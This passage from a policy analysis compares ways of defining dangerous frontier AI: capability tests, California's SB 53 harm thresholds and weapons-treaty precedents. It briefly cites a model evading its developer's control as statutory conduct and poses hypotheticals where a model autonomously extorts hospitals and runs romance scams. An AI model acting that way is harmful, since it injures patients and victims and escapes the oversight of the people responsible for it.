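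Shared evaluators could guard the tests and run them. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance an outside audit might provide. The lowest is about the best anyone achieves today, and they recommend that the leading companies reach the second soon. Auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't feasible yet. They also warn that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes.

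A national regulator can accept imperfect audits because it can punish a company that lies. A government that suspects a rival of hiding its best model cannot do this, so it would want something like the highest level. Shared evaluation therefore seems realistic much sooner within a country or among allies than between the United States and China.

Even good tests will leave some uncertainty, and the parties could decide in advance whether it counts for or against covering a model. They might cover any model whose plausible range of results reaches the threshold, much as OpenAI treated a model as High as a precaution. But under a five-point limit on uplift, this rule would have covered the models in Active Site's trial, because the range ran up to six points, even though the people who used them did slightly worse than those who didn't. That might be acceptable for a duty to report and retest,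 but it would be a poor basis for a ban.

### The five test systems

The table assumes testers find that A can carry out serious cyberattacks and help novices make biological weapons, and that B is only slightly less capable.

| System | Executive Order 14110's wording | Seoul statement's severe risks | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the leading model | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| B, distilled from A | Only if it has tens of billions of parameters | Yes, if it counts as frontier AI | Unknown, and perhaps exempt if it is cheap |
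| C, biological design | No, because it isn't general-purpose | Unclear | No, because only cyber capability counts |
| D, the leader of two years ago | Yes, if it could do the dangerous tasks | Unclear | Unclear, and too late for a review before release |
| E, the military copy of A | Yes | Doubtful, as the focus is on available models and non-state actors | As capable as A, but with no release to review |

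A rule about dangerous biological capability should cover C, a biological design model, but the capability thresholds in these texts exclude it because they apply only to general-purpose models. Biden's order covered C only through its separate compute threshold for biology.

Dropping that requirement wouldn't be enough if the rule also concerned help to novices. A novice wouldn't know what to do with a genetic sequence that C proposed, so a trial like Active Site's would probably find that C gave no uplift. Evaluators should instead compare trained virologists using C with trained virologists using only the design software they already have. CB-2 describes this danger better than the government texts do, but it is one company's policy. The most direct test, making C's most dangerous designs to see whether they work, would be too dangerous, so evaluators have to rely on harmless substitutes.

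A and C together could also cross a threshold that neither crosses alone, if A can operate C and guide a novice through the laboratory work. Testing one model at a time would miss this. The Seoul statement allows for it by mentioning the wider system a model is part of.

A rule that measures capability handles D better than a comparison with the best models does, because D's capabilities don't shrink when a rival releases a new model. A rule that measures uplift against a moving baseline loses this advantage. D becomes part of the baseline on the day its developer publishes the weights, and from then on it adds nothing to what people already have.

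E scores the same as A on every test. But the defence ministry may have wanted E for the same cyber capabilities that would put A over the threshold.

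## Definition by catastrophic harm

Some laws define catastrophe by the number of people hurt or the value of the property destroyed. Under California's SB 53, a risk from AI is catastrophic if it could lead to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. New York and Illinois have copied these figures. The other wording in these definitions excludes more risks than the thresholds do.

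### The figures

California's vetoed SB 1047 defined "critical harm" as mass casualties, with no number specified, or at least $500 million in damage, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, only mass casualties counted. An attack with such a weapon that made a city centre uninhabitable without hurting anyone could have qualified only under a catch-all for "other grave harms" of comparable severity.

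| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | One incident only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | No |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | One incident, scheme or course of conduct |
| New York's RAISE Act as first passed | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No |
| Current laws of California, New York and Illinois | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes |
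| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No |

The number of people harmed is, on its own, a poor guide to how broad a law is. The first version of New York's law, as published by the New York State Senate, covered harm to 100 or more people and banned developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Hochul objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The replacement, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lowered the figure to more than 50, which alone would have broadened the law, but it also added the single-incident condition, shortened the list of relevant crimes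 and dropped the ban.

The definition in the bill for the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* matched California's, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the enacted version "virtually identical". Capitol News Illinois (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. The definition may therefore become a national standard without action by Congress.

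OpenAI's framework uses much higher figures than California's law, defining "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" only $200 billion, OpenAI's figures are 40 times California's for casualties and 200 times California's for damage. California's law requires large developers to consider an attack that would kill 500 people, but a company that looked only for severe harm as OpenAI defines it could overlook one.

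Each pair of figures also equates harm to one person with an amount of property damage. That amount is $20 million in California's definition, $10 million in New York's first version, and roughly $100 million in OpenAI's. For comparison, the US Department of Transportation has recently valued preventing one death at a little over $13 million when weighing the costs of safety rules. The legislators probably didn't choose their ratios deliberately.

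Inflation will slowly make California's damage figure easier to reach. At 3 percent annual inflation, $1 billion in 2035 would be worth about $744 million in 2025 dollars. SB 1047 would have adjusted its figures every year, but SB 53 has no such rule. The state's annual review of SB 53 covers the definitions of frontier models and developers, but not the harm figures.

### SB 53's clause, piece by piece

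In AGORA's copy of SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's activities will "materially contribute" to harm above one of the two figures. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
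- evades the control of its developer or user

Under SB 53, the conduct and the scale of harm must occur together, so a model that escapes its developer's control but could do only minor damage creates no catastrophic risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the harm figures and these three kinds of conduct as four separate items, which could suggest that any one of them is enough.

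Because the clause concerns risk, it can apply before anyone is hurt. But the statute doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material", and it gives no minimum probability. Suppose a developer estimates a one-in-1,000 chance each year that its model will help someone start a pandemic that kills a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, 20 times the statute's casualty threshold, yet a lawyer could argue that the chance is too remote to be material. Another developer might report a risk with a far smaller expected toll because the accident it foresees is more likely.

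The developer's contribution can come from developing, storing, using or deploying the model. "Storing" covers the risk that someone will steal the weights from badly protected servers. New York's first version attributed harm done by another person to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented the harm or made it less serious. The "materially contribute" test is probably easier to satisfy, though no court seems to have interpreted it yet.

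The list of covered conduct narrowed as the bill went through the legislature. The July 2025 draft, summarised in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The final text covers cyberattacks only if they happen without meaningful human oversight. It therefore no longer covers a model that coaches a human hacker through each step, although this is one of the more obvious ways to misuse a model. The draft also included any serious or violent felony committed with limited human intervention, which the final text replaces with four listed crimes.

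"Single incident" is another late change, and the statute doesn't define it. If Nᵢ is the number of people killed or seriously injured in incident i, and Dᵢ is the property damage in dollars, the law asks whether

Nᵢ > 50 or Dᵢ > 1,000,000,000

for any one incident. It doesn't add the incidents together. A hundred accidents that kill ten people each cause 1,000 deaths without ever meeting the casualty figure. It also doesn't combine people and money, so an incident that injures 50 people and destroys $1 billion of property misses both figures.

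Legislators almost certainly meant "arising from a single incident" to apply to both the deaths and the property damage. A developer might argue that it limits only the property damage, which is mentioned directly before it. But the list of conduct is attached to the same phrase, so on that reading the deaths wouldn't have to involve any of the listed conduct.

The statute then excludes several risks, including those from information that the public can already get in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". This largely solves the moving-baseline problem of measuring uplift, because a developer can't defend its model by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same instructions. It could still point to a website where somebody has posted a chatbot's answer, since a website isn't a foundation model. The exclusion also applies only to information, not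 to help that a published protocol can't provide, such as working out from a photograph why an experiment failed.

The other exclusions cover lawful activity of the federal government, harm from a combination of programs if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm, and losses in share value.

### An attack just below the figures

Suppose a criminal tells a frontier model to extort money from a hospital group and leaves it to work alone for a week. The model shuts down the computers of 12 hospitals. As a result, 48 patients die or are seriously injured, and the property damage comes to $950 million. The model clearly contributed to the harm, and this was a single cyberattack without meaningful oversight. It falls outside the clause only because the casualties and damage are below its thresholds.

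| Change to the case | Would the harm meet the definition? |
|---|---|
| Three more patients suffer serious injuries | Yes, because the total is 51 |
| The hospital group's shares also lose $4 billion in value | No, because share losses don't count |
| The criminal directs every step, and 500 patients die | Probably not, because a human supervised the attack |
| The model attacks another group a month later, with the same results | Probably not, unless a court treats both attacks as one incident |

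The third row is the most troubling. Its death toll is ten times the figure in the law, but the law was written for models that act alone.

The exact threshold matters less before an attack, when the toll is uncertain, than after it. If casualties in attacks like this follow a Poisson distribution (a standard model of random variation) with an average of 48, about 35 percent of the attacks would hurt more than 50 people. Casualties in real attacks probably vary more than this. A developer who can foresee such an attack therefore can't dismiss it just because the most likely toll is slightly below the threshold.

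The figure can also determine whether a developer must report the attack to the state afterwards. Frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents", and some of these require only one injury, for example when a developer loses control of a model and it hurts someone. In the hospital case, though, the model did what its user wanted. The most relevant category is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and 48 casualties are probably too few to qualify, so the developer might have no duty to report the attack. The July draft would also have required a report whenever someone gained unauthorised access to the weights, but the final text requires one only if the access leads to death or bodily injury.

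### A slow harm spread over many incidents

Now suppose a different criminal has a model run romance scams without supervision. Over a year, it takes an average of $5,000 each from 400,000 people, a total of $2 billion. Theft by false pretences is on California's list, the model acts alone, and the total loss is twice the $1 billion damage figure. But each victim loses money in a separate conversation, and no single theft comes close to $1 billion.

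The July draft's words "scheme, or course of conduct" would have fitted this case well. New York's first version would probably have covered it too, since it set no limit on the number of incidents.

| Case | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as first passed | SB 53, July 2025 draft | Current state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital attack, 48 people and $950 million | Yes, above $500 million | No | No | No |
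| Scams, $2 billion over a year | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably not |

A prosecutor could argue that the whole scam operation is one incident, because one person started it with one instruction. This reading is reasonable, since "incident" is undefined. But legislators removed the phrase that would have settled the matter, and a court might conclude that they did so on purpose.

Slow harms can also fall outside a definition because it covers only certain kinds of conduct. Suppose millions of people ask a model for medical advice and it sometimes recommends the wrong dose, killing three people a month in different towns, or 180 over five years. SB 1047 and New York's first version might have covered these deaths if a human adviser who acted in the same way would have been grossly negligent. The current laws probably wouldn't cover them even if all 180 people had died on the same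 day, because bad advice isn't murder, assault, extortion or theft.

### Why a harm threshold can't pick out a model

A harm threshold describes an event, and the model is only one of its causes. For example, an attack on 12 hospitals using a model might hurt nobody if the hospitals had working paper records and spare equipment. Those precautions would lower the risk without changing the model's capabilities. So nobody can look up a model's catastrophic risk the way they can look up its training compute.

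A developer has to assess a model to learn whether it poses a catastrophic risk, so a law can't use the result to determine who must do the assessment. The state laws therefore use a compute threshold to determine which models are covered, and the harm clause to determine what large developers must look for. SB 53 also requires large developers to regularly inform the state about risks from internal use, but it doesn't directly forbid a developer from creating a catastrophic risk.

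The whistleblower part of SB 53 separates the two tests. It repeats the harm clause almost word for word but applies it to any foundation model, including those below the compute threshold. The employer must still be a frontier developer, and the protection covers only employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. Such an employee could warn officials about a dangerous small model that the rest of the statute does not cover.

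The same difference appears when the clause is applied to the five test systems.

| System | Could it contribute to a listed catastrophe? | Would SB 53's main rules count the risk? |
|---|---|---|
| A, the leading model | Yes | Yes |
| B, distilled from A | Yes, almost as easily as A | Probably not, but an employee could report it if A's developer made it |
| C, biological design | Yes, in skilled hands | No, because it isn't a foundation model |
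| D, the leader of two years ago | Possibly, and anyone can modify it | No, because it used too little compute |
| E, the military copy of A | Yes | Only in part |

For E, the result depends largely on which country's defence ministry has the copy. If the copy belongs to the US Department of Defense, the federal exclusion covers any risk from lawful operations. The exclusion does not apply to a foreign ministry, so the risk could count against A's developer, who supplied the copy.

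### Which harms count as catastrophic

None of the state laws counts discrimination, mass surveillance, job losses or the concentration of power as catastrophic. In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told its members that a few large companies dominate the market and that the possible effects on jobs, inequality, democracy and human rights were "profound", but the definition they were considering included none of these effects.

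Some people who called for regulation had wanted a broader view of the risks. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, begins with an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies described serious risks, ranging from deeper inequality to manipulation and misinformation to human extinction.

In 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues responded to a public call for a pause in AI development by arguing that talk of hypothetical future catastrophes distracts from harm that companies are already causing, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few hands. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions the contrast between slow harms and catastrophes. She distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, which happens suddenly, from an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions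 gradually weaken a society until a shock makes it collapse. If she is right, a rule that counts only harm from a single incident would cover the final shock at most, and not the disruptions that made the society vulnerable to it.

Supporters of a short list reply that a law needs harms that people can count and trace to a cause. Investigators can count the dead after a chemical attack. It is much harder to tell how many people lost their jobs because of one company's model rather than a recession or a rival's product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no clear effect of AI on overall employment so far, though there were some signs of weaker demand for young workers in exposed occupations. But the evidence on weapons is incomplete too. According to the same report, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models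 would help novices make biological weapons. Weapons risks are on the list because the harm could be severe and easy to recognise, even though job losses may be more likely.

The report's 2025 edition included labour markets, market concentration, the gap between countries in AI research, privacy, copyright and the environment among systemic risks. The 2026 edition has chapters on only two, labour markets and human autonomy. It doesn't define a catastrophe by a number of deaths, so it can't settle which harms belong in a statute. Not all legislators prefer a short list, since the EU's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights.

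Adding job losses to SB 53's clause would require rewriting nearly all of it. Mass unemployment isn't a single incident, damages no property in the ordinary sense and needn't involve a crime. The duties attached to the clause also fit badly, because a report within 15 days is useful after a cyberattack but not for a change that takes years. A separate threshold, such as a given fall in employment within an occupation over two years, would suit the harm better and could trigger different duties.

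### How governments rank the risks

No survey seems to have asked a broad range of governments to rank these risks, so the best evidence is what they sign and publish. In February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris. The statement's priorities included narrowing digital divides, avoiding market concentration, and protecting workers and the environment. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, and the British government complained that the statement didn't sufficiently address national security.

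Both governments then narrowed their view further. The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that same month and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The US also dropped "safety" from its institute's name in June, and officials told the institute to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

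Governments in the Global South, the poorer countries mainly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, tend to focus more on social and economic harm. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy warns about biased systems, lost jobs and damage to indigenous knowledge. This is understandable because few of these countries have companies that train frontier models, but all of them can suffer from hiring software that works badly for their citizens or from an industry whose profits go abroad.

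The division is only partly between South and North. France, Germany and Japan also signed in Paris, and India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had joined the 2024 Seoul statement, with its much narrower account of severe risks from weapons and loss of human oversight. China's AI safety framework of September 2025 includes both loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction, alongside social harms. These governments evidently don't reject the narrow list, and object more to an agenda that contains nothing else.

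Governments can agree on a short list of harms more easily partly because it doesn't implicate any of them. Every government can oppose bioterrorism, but many run surveillance programmes, and few would sign a treaty that classified their own programme as a catastrophe. SB 53 avoids the same conflict in domestic law by excluding the federal government's lawful activity. Prominent Chinese and Western researchers also agreed on a short list of red lines at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, which included no AI help with weapons of mass destruction and no autonomous cyberattacks that cause serious losses.

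Broad summit declarations have attracted more signatures than narrow ones, so the summit record doesn't show that narrow texts win more support. The Paris and New Delhi declarations each had more than twice as many countries as the Seoul statement. But a government commits to very little when it signs a broad, non-binding declaration that defines no terms. California is a closer test because its bills placed real duties on companies. SB 1047, which included an open-ended catch-all, was vetoed, while SB 53 became law after legislators narrowed its definitions to meet opponents' objections. They also removed independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, so the shorter list of harms may not be the main reason the bill succeeded.

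Who signs a treaty matters more than how many countries sign. Companies in the United States and China build most frontier models, and both countries already recognise the risks from weapons and cyberattacks. They could agree on a narrow list of harms without the rest of the world. Other countries would then have little reason to help enforce the agreement, for instance by reporting suspicious data centres on their territory, unless they got something in return, such as access to the technology or protection from its economic effects.

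## Definition by purpose and the record of weapons treaties

A definition by purpose classifies things by what people intend to do with them. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both some pen inks and mustard gas, so a treaty has to restrict poison-gas makers without hurting ink makers. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons therefore ban such materials only when their holders have no legitimate purpose for them. Systems A and E raise the same difficulty for AI, because E is a military copy of A and no measurement of the weights can distinguish them.

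### The general purpose criterion

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and has 189 parties, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Biological Weapons Convention*. The treaty defines what it bans by purpose instead of listing forbidden germs. In Article I, reproduced by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or keep biological agents or toxins whose kind or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A country may therefore keep anthrax to develop vaccines but not to use as a weapon.

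The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, uses the same approach, known as the general purpose criterion. Article II covers any chemical that can kill, harm or temporarily incapacitate people or animals through its action on life processes, and any chemical used to make one. All of these are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and their types and quantities must also fit those purposes. The permitted purposes are peaceful work such as industry and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military uses that don't depend on toxicity, such as fuelling rockets with poisonous propellant.

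The condition on types and quantities gives outsiders some evidence of intention, which nobody can inspect directly. A laboratory that tests gas masks can justify having a few grams of nerve agent, but not ten tonnes. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this condition the principle of consistency.

Both treaties apply to toxins regardless of their origin or method of production, so they already cover a toxin designed with System C, the biological design model, and made as a weapon. They probably don't cover System C itself, because the only equipment they ban is equipment for using the agents as weapons, such as a spray tank built for nerve gas.

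Parties have still disagreed about purpose. When Switzerland joined the biological convention, it reserved the right to decide for itself which equipment the treaty covered, since hardly any equipment is useful only for spreading germs. The United States objected that a state shouldn't decide this alone. It held that the ban covered items whose design showed they could only have the banned use, and items that someone had intended for that use. ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* says few items would meet those criteria.

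The chemical convention permits the use of toxic chemicals for law enforcement, which has caused a more serious dispute. Police may use tear gas on a crowd, though the convention bans it as a method of warfare. In 2002 Russian forces pumped fentanyl-like drugs into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Governments argued for years about whether the law enforcement exception covered such drugs. In 2021 the parties finally decided, by a vote, that using them as an aerosol was not consistent with law enforcement.

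### Lists for the inspectors

Inspectors need something they can count, so the Chemical Weapons Convention adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* sets out the criteria for each schedule.

| Schedule | Main reason for listing | Peaceful use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High risk, often because it has been a weapon | Little or none | Sarin |
| 2 | Significant risk, or importance in making a listed chemical | Not made in large commercial quantities | Thiodiglycol |
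| 3 | Past use as a weapon, or importance in making one | May be made in large commercial quantities | Phosgene |

The schedules determine what companies and governments must declare and what inspectors check. In Britain, a site that expects to produce more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year must declare this in advance, according to *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025), guidance from UKNA, the national authority for the convention. Smaller amounts don't require this declaration, but any amount is a chemical weapon if the owner intends to gas people with it.

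The annex states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", so an unlisted chemical can still be one. The Novichok nerve agent that attackers used in Salisbury, England, in 2018 was a chemical weapon because of its purpose, even though no schedule named Novichok agents at the time. The parties later added them to Schedule 1. Chlorine, which attackers have used repeatedly in Syria, is not on any schedule because industry needs it in enormous quantities.

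Under the general purpose criterion, the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban applies even to chemicals missing from its schedules. These chemicals are exempt from routine declarations and inspections, but any party can request a challenge inspection if it suspects cheating. AI laws that rely only on compute have no equivalent rule, so California's main duties do not apply to a model below 10²⁶ FLOP, however dangerous it is.

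The biological convention has the same kind of definition but no schedules and no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Russia's president acknowledged in 1992. Nobody seriously argued that the programme counted as peaceful under Article I. The definition was clear enough, but other countries had no reliable way to find out what Soviet laboratories were doing.

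### Lines drawn by number

The Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement among 35 countries, depends more on numbers. Since 1987 its members have agreed to be most reluctant to export complete rockets and drones that meet both of these conditions:

range ≥ 300 km and payload ≥ 500 kg.

The Missile Technology Control Regime's payload and range thresholds had a military basis. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* explains that 500 kg was considered the minimum weight of a first-generation nuclear warhead, and 300 km the minimum distance for a strategic strike. The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold for AI has no similar basis, since nobody has shown that a particular danger begins there.

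Even so, the figures no longer suited the members' aim once they agreed in 1992 to cover missiles for chemical and biological weapons as well. Such weapons can be much lighter than 500 kg, so many more missiles could carry them. Members then had to judge a buyer's intentions, which the Arms Control Association calls a more difficult and subjective assessment. AI legislators would face a similar problem if they set a compute threshold for large chatbots and later became worried about small biology models.

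The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) found it hard from the start to exclude purpose, because countries also want rockets for launching satellites. According to its website, the regime is not meant to impede national space programmes, but the technology in a space rocket is "virtually identical" to that in a ballistic missile. Members therefore ask buyers for assurances about how they will use the equipment and consider whether those assurances are credible.

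A government can also reinterpret a numerical limit when it becomes inconvenient. In July 2020 the United States announced that it would treat certain drones with top speeds below 800 km per hour as part of the less restricted category, even if they exceeded the range and payload limits. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *MTCR Fact Sheet* (2020) gives increased sales as one reason. Other MTCR members couldn't veto the exports.

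Still, the Arms Control Association credits the regime with slowing or stopping several missile programmes, including the Condor II, which Argentina, Egypt and Iraq were developing together. Iran and North Korea, which never joined, continued their own programmes.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its inspections of nuclear material using a "significant quantity", the approximate amount with which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. A country that diverts 7 kg of plutonium to a weapon has still broken its promise not to make one, so the number doesn't define the offence.

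Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. In a simplified model, if a plant could secretly divert r kg a month and the significant quantity is Q, inspectors must visit at least once every

T = Q ÷ r months.

At 2 kg a month, inspectors could leave four months between visits under the IAEA's figure, but only two under the American one. Moore therefore estimates that halving the IAEA's figure would require about twice as many inspections. The IAEA is short of money, so proposals to change the figure are politically sensitive.

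The experts who recommended the values in 1977 offered them as provisional guidelines, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The IAEA still uses them. A temporary compute threshold might last as long if budgets and company plans came to depend on it.

### Peaceful nuclear explosions

The *Treaty of Tlatelolco* (1967), which created a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Latin America, defines a nuclear weapon by both a physical property and a purpose. Under Article 5, a nuclear weapon is a device that can release nuclear energy "in an uncontrolled manner" and has characteristics "appropriate for use for warlike purposes". A physicist can test whether a device meets the first criterion, but the second is harder to apply because a nuclear explosive that can destroy a city can also be used for excavation.

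In the 1960s this was a practical question, because engineers were considering using nuclear explosions to dig a new canal between the Atlantic and the Pacific. Article 18 allows the parties to carry out nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, even with devices similar to those in weapons, if they comply with the rest of the treaty. During the negotiations, Brazil argued that countries should be free to make such devices themselves.

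The United States thought this would make the ban meaningless. It argued, in papers enclosed with the *Letter From the Under Secretary of State (Richardson)*, that the technology for peaceful devices was "indistinguishable" from that for weapons. A country could build a device to dig a canal and then use it in a war. The United States therefore understood Article 5 to cover every nuclear explosive device. Mexico agreed, but Brazil, Argentina and Nicaragua did not.

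Britain declared that the treaty wouldn't permit peaceful explosions until advances in technology produced devices that were "not capable of being used for weapons purposes". Nobody has made such a device. In a 1991 agreement, Brazil and Argentina renounced all nuclear explosive devices for as long as no one could technically distinguish peaceful ones from military ones.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 avoided arguments about purpose by covering all nuclear explosive devices. Article I, in UNODA's *Text of the Treaty*, applies to "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", so a party can't escape it by claiming that its device is for excavation. India, which never joined the treaty, called its first nuclear test, in 1974, a peaceful nuclear explosion.

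Defining weapons by purpose is useful for chemicals because peaceful uses are common and a weapons programme usually needs suspiciously large amounts. It failed for nuclear explosives because a single device is enough to destroy a city and the peaceful benefits were speculative. Frontier AI has many peaceful uses, as chlorine does, but a single copy might be enough to do great harm, as with a nuclear device.

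### Agreement without a general definition

The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, but it never defines "nuclear weapon". An American government summary, *Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, lists the five states that qualify: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. All other parties count as non-nuclear-weapon states. India and Pakistan now have nuclear weapons, but they could join the treaty only by promising not to have any.

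The missing definition has done little harm, probably because everybody recognises a nuclear explosion. Governments have argued much more about how far a country may go before it is "manufacturing" a weapon. AI has no equally recognisable event, so leaving "frontier AI" undefined in a treaty would create far more room for dispute.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff date made it easy to tell which states had which duties, but it also made the privileges of five countries permanent. That still affects discussions of AI. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that during negotiations on the UN's Global Digital Compact, some developing countries suspected that "AI safety" was a way to deny them the technology. She compared their worry to resentment of the treaty. An AI treaty that named the countries with frontier models on a given date would give them better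 grounds for that suspicion.

Governments have also made treaties against terrorism without agreeing on what terrorism is. They have adopted separate treaties against particular acts, such as hijacking aircraft (1970), taking hostages (1979) and bombing public places (1997). Since the 1990s they have tried to write a comprehensive convention, but they disagree about whether it should cover armed liberation movements and the actions of national armies.

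The bombing convention, for example, makes it an offence to unlawfully and intentionally place or detonate an explosive in a public place with the intent to kill, seriously injure or cause extensive destruction. A prosecutor has to prove the act and the intent, but not that the bomber was a "terrorist". The convention excludes the conduct of armed forces in an armed conflict, which comes under the laws of war, so its drafters didn't have to settle the question that has blocked the comprehensive convention.

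Treaties that name specific acts may not cover a new kind of attack. A 1999 convention against financing terrorism partly solves this problem. It covers paying for the acts named in earlier treaties and for any other act intended to kill or seriously injure civilians, if the purpose is to intimidate a population or compel a government to do something. That is close to a general definition of terrorism, and many governments have joined the treaty even though they can't agree on such a definition.

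### The autonomous weapons talks

The longest international attempt to define a dangerous kind of AI concerns lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Christof Heyns, a UN human-rights investigator, raised the issue in 2013. Talks began the next year under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately.

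Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as "defined by what they do rather than what they look like". They don't have to use AI, since a simple sensor can trigger an attack. But governments and organisations have disagreed about how independent a weapon has to be to count as autonomous.

| Source | What makes a weapon autonomous | Effect |
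|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense, since 2012 | Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention | Covers some missile defences already in use |
| Red Cross, 2021 | It selects and applies force to targets without human intervention | Also covers some existing weapons |
| British military doctrine, 2017 | It can understand higher-level intent and choose a course of action without human oversight | Covers no known weapon |
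| China, 2018 | It is lethal, free of human control throughout its task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond human expectations | Covers almost nothing an army would want |

China's definition would have let it support a ban without giving up much, because the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks and few commanders would buy a weapon they couldn't turn off. The American definition is much broader, but the United States could accept it because it belongs to an internal policy that requires extra review of such weapons and doesn't ban them.

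By 2026 the gap had narrowed. A group of government experts, which works by consensus, agreed on elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, said that states had clarified the core issues and urged them to agree on a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty.

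The final text of the review conference in Geneva that November gives the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed negotiating a binding agreement, as NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which draws on the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Most countries favoured binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them.

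Lack of political will explains this setback better than lack of a definition. The United States has had a workable definition since 2012 but still opposed a binding agreement. The delegations that rejected the word "negotiate" were resisting a commitment, and a clearer description of the weapons wouldn't have changed that. Under the convention's consensus rule, a few unwilling states could block the others.

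The parties to the same treaty have agreed on a definition when the major powers wanted one. In 1995 they banned laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness as one of their combat functions. Soldiers could keep laser rangefinders, even though these might blind someone by accident. The agreement was easier because no army yet depended on blinding lasers, whereas several already use weapons with considerable autonomy.

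NetNewsLedger lists definitions among the remaining disagreements, and the conference's president said that the next two years would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate. States may also have accepted the experts' wording because it doesn't bind them yet. If the instrument becomes a treaty, states that want to keep their weapons will have a reason to reopen the wording, because a narrow definition would let them join without giving anything up.

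### Military exclusions in AI law

General AI laws also use purpose to set their scope, mostly to exempt armies and intelligence services. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private contractor does the work. One reason is that the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states.

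The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. According to the Act's explanatory text, a system supplied for both military and civilian purposes must comply with the Act. If an army lends its system to the police, even temporarily, the Act also covers the police use. Companies therefore can't avoid the Act by finding one military customer for a commercial product.

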